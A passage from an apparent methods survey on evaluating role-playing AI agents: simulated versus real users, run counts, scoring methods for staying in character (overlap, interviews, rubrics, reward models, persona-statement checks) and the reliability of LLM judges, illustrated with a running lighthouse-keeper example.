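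The simulated user adds a further difficulty because it is also a role-playing agent with faults. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent on 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Still, the measured gap of about 9 points is larger than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

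### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most comparisons between model-played users and real people come from tests of assistants. They show how well a model plays a customer, student or writer, but they are less direct evidence of how well it plays someone who chats with a character like Socrates for fun.

The largest of these is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 models given the same tasks and agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Part of the reason may be that the simulated customers gave more details at once and complained less. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's.

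The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. CoSER 8B, trained to play characters from novels, scored 67.2, so that skill does not seem to carry over to playing an ordinary customer. A prompt written to correct the known faults lowered GPT-5 mini's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Most of the models in this comparison are now old, and the people were also playing assigned roles.

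A person paid to play a customer returning shoes won't decide to keep them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* therefore compares simulated customers with real purchase records, and finds that the simulations are distorted mostly for people who didn't buy. A simulated user can match a human role-player's style and still leave at a different point than a real customer would.

The errors also differ between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real success, averaged across levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for the African American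 Vernacular English speakers. A test with only simulated customers would have hidden much of this difference.

The finding that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks is less secure. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated runs, and real users succeeded on them 30.8% of the time. But because the tasks were selected for those failures, the success rate would tend to rise on any new attempt, including another simulated one.

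Newer models have subtler faults. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* tested models on 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The models wrote the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It seemed to respond to whether the assistant was right, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often to challenges (43.4%) than to endorsements (23.6%), but it objected far more often than real users. How often a simulated user objects and what makes it object therefore need separate checks.

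*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable evidence. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people received help with mathematics or with writing a document, then had GPT-4o play the same users. When GPT-4o had only basic information about each user, assistants' ratings in the simulated conversations had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a detailed profile of the user's knowledge and style raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. However, the researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation that GPT-4o was about to simulate. An evaluator inventing new users wouldn't have that information and should probably expect a lower correlation.

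Training a simulator on real conversations also helps. For *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, five volunteers each wrote about 1,000 messages to role-playing agents, and the researchers trained one simulator per person. A judge tried to pick the human message from pairs of human and simulated messages. It chose the simulator's message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but chose the message from a general model told to act as the user only 18% of the time. This is the most relevant evidence for role-play, though it covers only five people. The judge also compared single messages that followed a genuine history, so a simulator could pass this test and still drift over a whole conversation.

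In *MIMESIS* (2026), which addresses whole conversations, a trained user simulator with 9 billion parameters scored 94.0 for matching the behaviour of people in reference conversations, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. A bigger general model is therefore not necessarily better at simulating a user. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), more realistic simulated users tend to make assistants look worse, because cooperative users hide the assistants' weaknesses.

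Before using a simulator, an evaluator can replay some real sessions with it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes three checks: whether the simulated user keeps pursuing the original goal, sticks to the person's explicit requirements, and writes and judges as that person did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. For the bus driver, a dozen students might be enough to show that real students ask vaguer questions than the simulated student, but not to rank two similar agents.

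### When a fixed history is the better choice

A fixed history is better for testing how an agent responds to one particular event, such as whether the driver gives the same age after the student has misstated it, or whether the villain stops when the player gives a safety signal. In a free conversation, the event may never happen, or may happen at a different point for each agent.

Fixed histories also work well for comparing two versions of the same agent, as in the Smallville ablation. They are the natural choice when a real person's next message is available for comparison, as in the study of users who push back.

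Using several conversation histories limits the influence of any one writer. The histories should include clumsy conversations as well as polished ones, and no single competitor should have written the character's side. If the budget allows, the evaluator can let each agent hold its own conversations, then have every agent continue all of them. An agent that continues other agents' histories well but does badly in its own conversations probably steers its own in an unhelpful direction.

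### How many runs are needed

Three runs is a common choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues, Seshadri and colleagues, and Ryu and colleagues all used three, while *Beyond Borrowed Histories* used two for each combination of user, character and agent. Three runs give a very rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

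The right number depends on the difference the evaluator needs to detect. Suppose two agents play the same characters and receive scores out of 5. Repeated conversations with one character vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true gap between the agents varies across characters with a standard deviation of 0.2. With C characters and R runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

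√[(0.2² + 2 × 0.5² / R) / C]

| Runs per character | 20 characters | 60 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.2, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 0.07. That takes nine runs of each character with 20 characters (180 conversations per agent), but only two runs of each with 60 characters (120 conversations per agent). A pilot with a few characters and five or more runs of each can supply realistic values for the formula.

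These runs measure chance variation with one simulated user. They can't show whether the result would reverse with a different user, so part of the budget should go to a second simulator built on a different model. If the agents' ranking changes between the two simulators, more runs with either one won't show which ranking real users would produce.

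## Scoring whether the agent stays in character

After the test conversation, the evaluator scores how faithfully the agent played the character. An agent can get the facts about a character right but her manner wrong, or the reverse, and scoring methods differ in which of these failures they detect.

Suppose a persona consists of four statements: Edda keeps a lighthouse, lives alone, never learned to swim, and is curt with strangers. A visitor asks whether she swims there in summer. One agent replies, "What a wonderful question! I never learned to swim, but I'd love to hear about your favourite beaches!" Another replies, "Every morning. Mind the step." The first reply is correct about her swimming but too warm for her character, while the second is suitably curt but contradicts the statement that she never learned to swim.

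| Method | Warm reply | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference answer "No. Never learned to swim." | 0.35 out of 1 | 0 |
| Personality rating: agreeableness from 1 to 5, where Edda should be low | 5 | 1 |
| Rubric, each quality from 1 to 7 | Memory 7, personality 1 | Memory 1, personality 7 |
| Reward model with separate marks | High for accuracy, low for manner | Low for accuracy, high for manner |
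| Persona statements satisfied | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sentences that fit her personality | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The overlap scores and the count of statements follow from formulas explained below. The other entries are what a careful scorer would probably give.

### Overlap with a reference answer

ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and in the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reply m words and the reference n words, a common version of the score is

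2L / (m + n)

The warm reply has 18 words and shares "never learned to swim" with the five-word reference, so it scores 8/23, or 0.35. The curt reply shares nothing and scores 0, but so does "Can't. I'd sink.", which is exactly what Edda would say. If the reference had been "Swim? No. Mind the step.", the warm reply would score 0.09 and the curt one, which is still false, would score 0.60. The ranking depends on which of several good replies the reference's author happened to write.

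*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng et al., 2023) reduced this problem by using three kinds of reference. Its benchmark, RoleBench, has 168,093 samples for 95 English-speaking and 5 Chinese-speaking characters. For a general instruction, it compares the reply with a plain answer to measure accuracy and with an in-character answer to measure style. For a question about the character's own life, it compares the reply with an answer that contains the relevant knowledge. If asked how many items are in a list of three fruits, an agent playing Hannibal Lecter might say "Three, my dear" and then admire the selection. This raises the style score but lowers the overlap with the plain answer, even though the count is correct.

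GPT-4 wrote the in-character reference answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reference answers about characters' lives. Expert reviewers judged that 77% of 200 samples conveyed the character's style, personality and knowledge correctly and elegantly, so even an answer that matches its reference perfectly is not always a good performance. The references also gave an advantage to RoleGPT, the GPT-4 agent that had written the in-character answers. It scored 57.6 for style in English, while the next best system, Character.AI, scored 41.9.

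Overlap scores also ranked models differently than human raters did. Character.AI averaged 39.3 across the three kinds of English reference, while RoleLLaMA, a small model fine-tuned on RoleBench, averaged 36.2. But when raters compared each model's replies with RoleGPT's, they preferred RoleLLaMA's in 52.0% of comparisons and Character.AI's in only 30.2%.

Training on similar data can greatly raise overlap scores. In *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.196 on BLEU, another overlap measure, after fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data. The standard version scored 0.022, and GPT-4o, which had written the data, scored 0.029. The fine-tuned model had learned how the dataset phrases its answers, which does not make it better than GPT-4o at playing a role. *RoleMRC* therefore also uses an LLM judge that is given no reference answer and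 decides, yes or no, whether a reply meets a stated requirement. Such judges have largely replaced overlap scores, which remain useful when the wording is nearly fixed, as with a catchphrase or the name of a tablet.

### Personality questionnaires and interviews

A personality test needs only a description of the character, not a reference reply. The simplest version gives the agent a questionnaire to fill in as the character. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to this in *InCharacter*. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 conflicts with the instruction to play a role, so agents may refuse or do it badly, and the number may not match how the agent behaves. In their example, an agent playing Zhong Li, a video game character, strongly disagrees on the questionnaire that he values artistic experiences, but when an interviewer asks him about art, he says that it transcends reality.

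Their alternative copies the structured interviews that clinicians use:

1. A language model turns each questionnaire item into an open question, and a person checks it.
2. The interviewer asks each question in a separate conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. A second model reads the answers with the character's name removed. It either converts each answer into a questionnaire option or rates the whole trait from several answers.
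4. The evaluator compares the result with labels from people who know the character, ignoring traits on which they were divided.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues used 14 questionnaires to test agents playing 32 characters. The table shows results for the Big Five and for 16Personalities, a popular test related to the Myers–Briggs types. GPT-4 interpreted the answers in every row.

| Method | Big Five: single traits correct | Big Five: whole profile correct | 16Personalities: single traits correct | 16Personalities: whole profile correct |
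|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 63.3% | 7.3% | 65.6% | 21.9% |
| Questionnaire, reasoning first | 67.1% | 9.4% | 66.9% | 24.0% |
| Interview, traits rated directly | 76.6% | 31.2% | 80.7% | 44.8% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.7% is for single traits, where random guessing would give 50%. Even with the interview, the results were correct on all of a character's traits less than half the time.

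The comparison also can't fully establish that interviews measure personality better. When a result doesn't match the labels, the test may be wrong, or it may be right and the agent out of character. Higher agreement with the labels therefore favours the interview only if the agents portrayed their characters well, which is what the test was meant to measure. Evidence from consistency depends less on that assumption. On the Big Five, scores for different questions about the same trait had a standard deviation of 28% of the scale with the questionnaire and 20% with interview answers converted to options.

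The stability of models' questionnaire answers, which is often questioned, depends on what changes between tests. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the same questionnaire, the answers varied by only about 2% of the scale, and they cite *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) as verifying the Big Five questionnaire's reliability on GPT-3.5. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), agents gave stable answers before and after a conversation, and three psychologists who did not know the assigned traits rated the portrayals above 4.5 out of 5. However, *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which models' answers changed with punctuation, the order of the options or a negated question.

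The more serious objection is that even stable answers may not predict how an agent behaves. *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents* (2024) reports that agents' numerical answers often did not match their explanations. Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o play people with assigned traits in three tasks and measured the share of sentences that fitted the trait. The share was 73% in an interview based on a questionnaire, 58% in essays and 52% in social media posts. For a close-minded person, it fell from 79% in the interview to 26% in essays and 23% in posts.

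An interview question that mentions a trait prompts the agent to display it, so this result counts against InCharacter's method as well as questionnaires. Models newer than GPT-4o may be steadier, but an evaluator should check that before relying on an interview. Researchers still use the method. In *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025), for example, a model converts each interview answer into a number from 1 to 7.

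### Rubrics for an LLM judge

An early rubric, or set of written criteria for an LLM judge, comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, who trained models to play nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. The researchers put 1,307 interview questions to the agents, and GPT-3.5 marked the replies on a seven-point scale for five qualities:

- memorization: recalling the people and events in the character's life
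- values: judging situations as the character would
- personality: thinking, speaking and reacting like the character
- hallucination: avoiding knowledge the character could not have
- stability: staying in character over a long conversation

The judge scored one quality at a time, following written steps. For personality, it identified the traits the agent had shown, listed the character's real traits from the profile, compared the two lists and gave a score. In preliminary tests, Shao and colleagues found this method more reliable than simply asking for a score.

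Shao and colleagues averaged the five marks to get a believability score. Averaging only the marks for memory and personality would give both Eddas a score of 4.

The judge's scores may also reflect something other than the quality named in the rubric. The trained agents beat other models of the same size on every quality except values, and Shao and colleagues suspect the exception was due to their agents' shorter replies. If so, the judge was partly scoring how much an agent said about its values, which would penalise any character who says little.

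*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) extended rubric scoring from nine famous figures to 200 personas and 10,000 questions. It combines its five kinds of test, described earlier, into a PersonaScore from 1 to 5. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), the best of ten models was GPT-4.5 with 4.51 and the worst was Claude 3 Haiku with 3.64. GPT-4.1 had the same score as Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily better at playing personas. The rubric may also be unable to distinguish a competent performance from an excellent one, since most of its scale goes unused.

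*Beyond Recall* points out a different limit. PersonaGym tests whether an agent presents its persona consistently, but an agent can keep up the right voice without predicting what the person would decide in a new situation. For example, an agent could play a convincingly curt Edda for an hour and still get her decisions wrong by having her leave the lamp unlit in a storm to go to a party.

More recent benchmarks have changed what the judge reads and how many judges there are. CoSER's judge reads a whole scene, lists its flaws, and deducts points for them. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the agent plays the main character in simulated scenes. Three models score it independently, and a fourth resolves the disagreement if their scores differ by more than a set amount.

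Some rubrics are poorly written. The rating prompt in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) combines seven considerations, including character consistency, plot progression and safety, into a single mark. It also gives the judge two conflicting scales, first 1 to 10 and then integers from 0 to 9. Marks from such a prompt would not show whether the judge had preferred the warm Edda for her honesty or for her charm.

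### Reward models trained on human ratings

Tu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterEval*, trained a reward model called CharacterRM for their Chinese benchmark. GPT-4 extracted the conversations from novels and scripts, people checked them, and the character profiles came from an online encyclopedia. Besides a personality test, the benchmark has twelve measures, which *CPO* (2025) lists as follows:

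| Heading | Measures |
|---|---|
| Conversational ability | Fluency, coherence, consistency |
| Character consistency | Knowledge exposure, knowledge accuracy, knowledge hallucination, behaviour, utterance |
| Attractiveness | Human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression, empathy |

People rated replies on these measures, and CharacterRM learned to predict their ratings. Edda's warm reply should score well on knowledge accuracy and badly on utterance, which concerns how the character speaks. It might also score well on empathy, which Edda isn't supposed to show to strangers. Averaging all twelve measures would therefore favour friendly characters.

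He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Crab*, argue that CharacterEval's measures overlap and are too many for a short conversation. They use six: fluency, relevance, role language, role knowledge, emotional expression and engagement. Their account also shows how researchers build a reward model for role-play:

1. They wrote a guide for annotators and revised it three times after feedback.
2. They had ChatGPT write poor dialogues, which made up 30% of the material, so that the ratings would cover the whole scale.
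3. Annotators read each reply with the conversation before it and rated every quality from 0 to 3.
4. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 80% of the rated dialogues. The model read the scoring instructions and the conversation and learned to write the human marks.
5. They used the remaining 20% to test it.

A score of 1 on the rating scale means that a dialogue either largely fails a criterion or doesn't address it at all. A character who never had occasion to show emotion therefore gets the same score as one who showed the wrong emotion. Because ChatGPT wrote the bad examples, the reward model may have learned to mark down ChatGPT's style as well as poor role-play.

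He, Huang and colleagues also used their reward model to decide how to improve their own role-playing models. The best of these scored 2.23 out of 3 on the reward model, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 2.15 and GPT-4 with 2.13. This lead is small enough that tuning their models to the reward model could explain all of it.

Reward models also become outdated. In June 2026, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* still scored replies with the original reward models of CharacterEval and CharacterBench. Using the same scorers keeps new results comparable with old ones. But CharacterEval's reward model, CharacterRM, dates from 2024 and was trained on ratings of the replies available then, so it may be poor at ranking replies better than any in its training data.

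*CPO* uses comparisons instead of absolute marks. Each pair of models takes part in 50 simulated conversations of 15 turns, and the evaluator chooses the better performance. Choosing the better of two portrayals of Edda is often easier than deciding whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. However, the result is only a ranking, so both portrayals may still be bad.

### Checking each statement in the persona

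*Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (Peng and Shang, 2024) scores a reply against every statement in the persona. The reply has to convey the statements that are relevant to the question and avoid contradicting the rest. For example, if Edda's persona says that she can't swim and also mentions a lighthouse, her reply to a question about swimming should say that she can't swim but need not bring up the lighthouse.

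Small classifiers estimate the probabilities, so each statement gets a value between 0 and 1:

P(satisfied) = P(relevant) × P(conveyed) + [1 − P(relevant)] × P(not contradicted)

Adding these values gives the APC score, short for active-passive-constraint, which is the expected number of satisfied statements. Most statements in a long persona are irrelevant to any one question and easy to satisfy. Peng and Shang therefore subtract what a reply that neither conveys nor contradicts anything would earn:

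ΔAPC = APC − sum of [1 − P(relevant)]

For Edda, only the statement about swimming is relevant. Assume the classifiers are certain and correct.

| Statement | Warm reply | Curt reply | "No. Can't swim." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to swim (relevant) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps a lighthouse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt with strangers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| APC | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ΔAPC | 0 | 0 | 1 |

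The warm and curt replies get the same score, but the rows show which statement each one violated, so a designer knows what to fix. Peng and Shang give a similar example with Alice, an introverted guitarist they invented. They traced the problems in a poor reply to two statements about her. The reply left out where she plays and contradicted her introversion.

Under this formula, a relevant statement adds nothing to the score whether the reply contradicts it or leaves it out. "Mind the step" on its own would also have a ΔAPC of 0, so Edda's false claim that she swims every morning lowers her score no more than dodging the question would. An evaluator who cares about false claims should count contradictions of relevant statements separately.

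Peng and Shang trained the classifiers, which have about 300 million parameters each, on GPT-4's labels for questions and replies involving Beethoven, Newton and Socrates. The classifiers matched GPT-4 on about 90% of test cases. That accuracy is good for a persona of four statements but less reassuring for a long one. Peng and Shang's Martin Luther King has 599 statements, so an error rate of 10% would mean about 60 wrong labels for every reply. The agents' ΔAPC scores for him ranged from 6.8 to 19.9. The real error rate is probably lower, since most irrelevant statements are easy to recognise, and some errors will affect all agents alike. Still, small score differences between agents with long personas are not very reliable.

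The method also uses the persona as its only standard. Shao and colleagues treat it as a failure if Beethoven can write a sorting program in Python. Peng and Shang accept a Spartacus who recommends books on programming, unless the persona includes a statement that he knows nothing of modern technology. When they added that statement, their agent declined to answer. Their approach suits designers who want an ancient hero to chat about modern life, but those designers have to write down any limits they do want.

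### Scoring each sentence of the reply

A long reply can be in character on average and still contain a sentence the character would never say. Shin and colleagues therefore split replies into sentences. GPT-4o rates each one from 1 to 5 for the assigned trait, leaving out sentences that reveal nothing about it. A low trait should score below 2.33, a high one at least 3.67 and a neutral one in between. The researchers define three measures:

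- Accuracy is the share of sentences in the target range.
- Internal consistency is 1 − SD × 2 / (5 − 1), where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores. It is 1 if all sentences score the same and 0 if half score 1 and half score 5.
- Retest consistency compares several replies to the same prompt. It uses the earth mover's distance D, which is how far one set of scores would have to shift, on average, to match another. The measure is 2 × (1 − D / 4) − 1, and it runs from −1 to 1.

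Suppose Edda, whose agreeableness should be low, describes her day in ten sentences. Nine are gruff and score 1. In the tenth, she tells the visitor that he is the dearest friend she has ever had, which scores 5. The third column shows a milder lapse, where the tenth sentence is only polite and scores 3.

| Measure | One sentence scores 5 | One sentence scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | (9 × 1 + 5) / 10 = 1.4 | (9 × 1 + 3) / 10 = 1.2 |
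| Is the average in the target range? | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | 9 / 10 = 0.9 | 9 / 10 = 0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Internal consistency | 1 − 1.2 × 2 / 4 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.7 |

Both replies are fully in character by the average. Accuracy shows that one sentence is off but not how badly, because it counts each sentence only as inside or outside the target range. Internal consistency separates the serious lapse from the mild one much more clearly than the average does. But it can't replace accuracy, because an Edda who was affectionate in all ten sentences would be perfectly consistent and still out of character.

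The lapse would barely lower retest consistency. If Edda told the story again in ten gruff sentences, the distance between the two replies would be 0.4 and retest consistency would be 0.8.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models with 15 personas, each with a high, neutral or low level of one Big Five trait. Accuracy by sentence correlated at 0.91 with accuracy based on one overall mark per reply, so the overall mark may be enough for a rough ranking of models. The two measures differed mainly when some models played people low in a trait, because the models' replies got the right overall mark but contained sentences that contradicted the persona. Longer replies were not much worse than shorter ones, but all were only 100 to 300 words long.

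Splitting a reply into sentences removes context, which is a particular problem for neutral personas. Shin and colleagues show two essays GPT-4o wrote as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One describes a steady, uneventful day and gets full marks. In the other, the writer enjoys coffee with friends, finds it draining and later wants to be alone. This second essay scores 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency, but it may be in character, since many people in the middle of the scale would recognise that day.

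The measure itself may therefore cause some of the low scores for neutral personas. But GPT-4o did have trouble playing these personas. Its neutral characters averaged 4.17 in social media posts, which is outside the neutral range even without splitting the posts into sentences.

If one bad sentence from a product can do harm, the evaluator should also report the share of replies with at least one serious lapse. If 20 of 100 ten-sentence replies each contain one such lapse, accuracy is 98% by sentence but only 80% by reply.

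## Checking whether the judge can be trusted

Almost every score for staying in character depends on a model's judgement, whether the model applies a rubric, predicts human ratings or labels one sentence at a time. If the judge favours friendly replies, it will score a warm Edda above the curt lighthouse keeper her persona describes, and adding test conversations will make the result look more precise without correcting the bias. Evaluators therefore have people score some of the same replies and compare the two sets of scores. The choice of statistic matters because the same scores can show 90% agreement by one measure and very little by another.

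### Agreement, correlation and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of replies to which the judge and a person give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but two raters who give nearly everything the same mark will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each gave out the same number of each mark, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

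Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 of Edda's replies as in or out of character.

| | Person: in character | Person: out of character | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: in character** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Judge: out of character** | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 replies. Each marks 93% of the replies as in character, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The judge found only two of the seven replies that the person thought were out of character. A judge that marked every reply as in character would have a higher raw agreement, 93%, but a kappa of 0.

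The same 90% agreement can also be a good result. If half the replies were out of character and the raters disagreed on five in each direction, kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean either that the judge is poor or that the sample had too few bad replies to test it. Adding more bad replies to the sample shows which explanation is right.

Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Both ignore a constant error, so a judge that scores every reply two points higher than a person does has a correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of zero. This error is harmless if the evaluator only wants to know which of two agents is better, but it matters if a hospital accepts any simulated patient that scores at least 4, because it will accept patients that a person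 would give a 2.

For scores from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one. Krippendorff's alpha does the same and can handle more than two raters.

### What published checks show

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that give one person emotional support over many months. GPT-4o rated conversations from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. The chatbots don't play characters, but much role-play research uses the same scoring method. The researchers then compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's for two versions of one chatbot, using 30 dialogues.

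| What the chatbot could consult | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation | Mean difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 70% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved sessions | 86.7% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The version with the higher agreement has the much lower kappa. Chen and colleagues explain that people gave its dialogues marks close to the maximum, and they argue that exact agreement and the mean difference are better guides then. They are right that a low kappa here doesn't prove the judge is bad. But they also conclude that the judge captures meaningful distinctions, which can't be shown with dialogues that nearly all deserve the same mark. An agreement of 86.7% on 30 dialogues means the raters disagreed on four.

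A small mean difference can also look like strong agreement. The largest possible difference on this scale is 4 points, so someone could describe a difference of 0.17 as 96% agreement. If people's marks averaged 4.8, a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 would reach 95% by the same calculation.

The judge did better on factual questions about the user's history, where it had a reference answer. Its kappa on these was 0.72 for one version and 0.69 for the other. A judge that passes a test on factual questions still needs a separate test on role-play.

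*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports how well three model judges agreed when scoring murder mystery games, in which each player has a character, a secret and some of the clues. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 samples of role-play out of 10. Kappa among the judges was 0.47, and pairwise Pearson correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Agreement was higher when they scored explanations of the crime, for which they had reference answers, with a kappa of 0.58 and correlations of 0.79 to 0.87.

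Zhong and colleagues take the agreement among the three judges as evidence that no single judge dominates the result. That is fair, but agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right, since models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. Comparison with human scores is more useful. For role-play, the average of the three judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with human scores. The average differed from the human score by three points or more in 14% of cases, while most of the stronger models in the study were within two points of one another. Scores like these can distinguish agents over many samples, but they are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a single reply.

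### Recognising who is speaking

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a simpler ability, identifying which character is speaking. They argue that a judge that can't do this can't assess how well someone plays a character. Each question shows two turns of dialogue. The judge knows who speaks first and divides its confidence among several candidates for the second speaker, each with a profile. Of the questions, 26,208 come from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which an expert explains a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert. For the videos, the judge has to identify the level.

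The researchers made the questions hard by using incorrect options whose profiles resembled the correct candidate's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, with 68.8% correct. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0% and GPT-4o, a common judge in role-play studies, only 40.9%. Twenty undergraduates and doctoral students averaged 90.8% on a sample of 50 questions.

In one published error, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified the speaker of a line from Harry Potter. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him and then says he wants to know what someone is up to. The reply tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Ron is the speaker, but the model gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron 10%, because the measured tone didn't match Ron's usual style. A judge that reasons this way might give a low score to a line that Ron speaks in the book.

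The study also offers some practical guidance on choosing a judge:

- Worked examples in the prompt helped. With five of them, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 43.3% to 54.1% on the novels.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model made almost no difference.
- Extra training for role-play made judges worse. On the novels, Doubao-1.5-pro scored 44.9% and its role-play version 38.7%.
- Models trained to reason usually did better. QwQ-32B scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a similar model without that training.

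### How the questions were selected

The 68.8% and 90.8% scores come from different sets of questions. The researchers began with more than 110,000 cases. They removed replies of fewer than 25 tokens (short pieces of text), then removed every case in which the model Qwen-max assigned more than 50% confidence to the right speaker. That left 28,565 cases. Qwen-max scored 36.1% on these, but it had correctly answered every case removed in the second step. If short replies account for few of the removals, it named the right speaker in about four out of five of the original cases. PersonaEval therefore measures how well judges identify speakers in difficult dialogue, and its scores give little indication of how often judges misidentify speakers in general.

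Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour cases that are hard for Qwen models and others like them. They point out that they kept cases where Qwen-max was uncertain as well as those it got wrong, and they recommend filtering with several different models in future.

The human sample used a different selection of 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence, so the model's score on them was zero by design. The researchers call this choice conservative, arguing that if people do well on questions that are hard for a model, they would probably do even better on the whole benchmark.

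This would follow if the same questions were hard for people and models, but the selection may well have favored questions that are easier for people than the average question in the benchmark. When a dialogue could belong to either of two characters, a good model spreads its confidence between them, so the question never enters the human sample. A confident error is more likely where the text contains a clear clue that the model missed, as with Harry's thought about Ron. The results by source are also a reason for caution. People answered 93% of the questions from novels correctly but only 60% of those from screenplays. There were only three screenplay questions, all in Chinese, and some participants may have needed a translation tool. Giving people and models the same random sample of questions would have avoided the problem.

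The published examples also contain errors. In one, "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" are listed as separate candidates. In another, from *A Storm of Swords*, the researchers' analysis identifies the speaker as Tyrion Lannister, but the label marks his father Tywin as correct. If that label is also in the dataset, a judge that recognised Tyrion would be marked wrong.

A judge also probably doesn't need to be able to identify the speaker, because an evaluator normally names the speaker and asks whether the reply fits. Many lines would suit both Ron and Hermione, and a judge that can't tell which of them said "you're getting a bit obsessed" could still notice that an explanation of tax law is out of character for Ron. Identifying a speaker also depends on plot clues, such as who is in the room, that have little to do with the quality of a performance. The ability isn't sufficient either, since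 a judge may know that Edda is speaking and still reward her for being charming. PersonaEval would be more convincing if judges with higher scores on it also agreed better with people about role-play, but the study did not test this.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer versions scored much higher, with GPT-4.1 at 58.2%, 17 points above GPT-4o. The results are a good reason to distrust the many conclusions in role-play research that rest on GPT-4o's judgement, but they don't show how well a current model would judge.

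### PRISM: separate questions and finer scores

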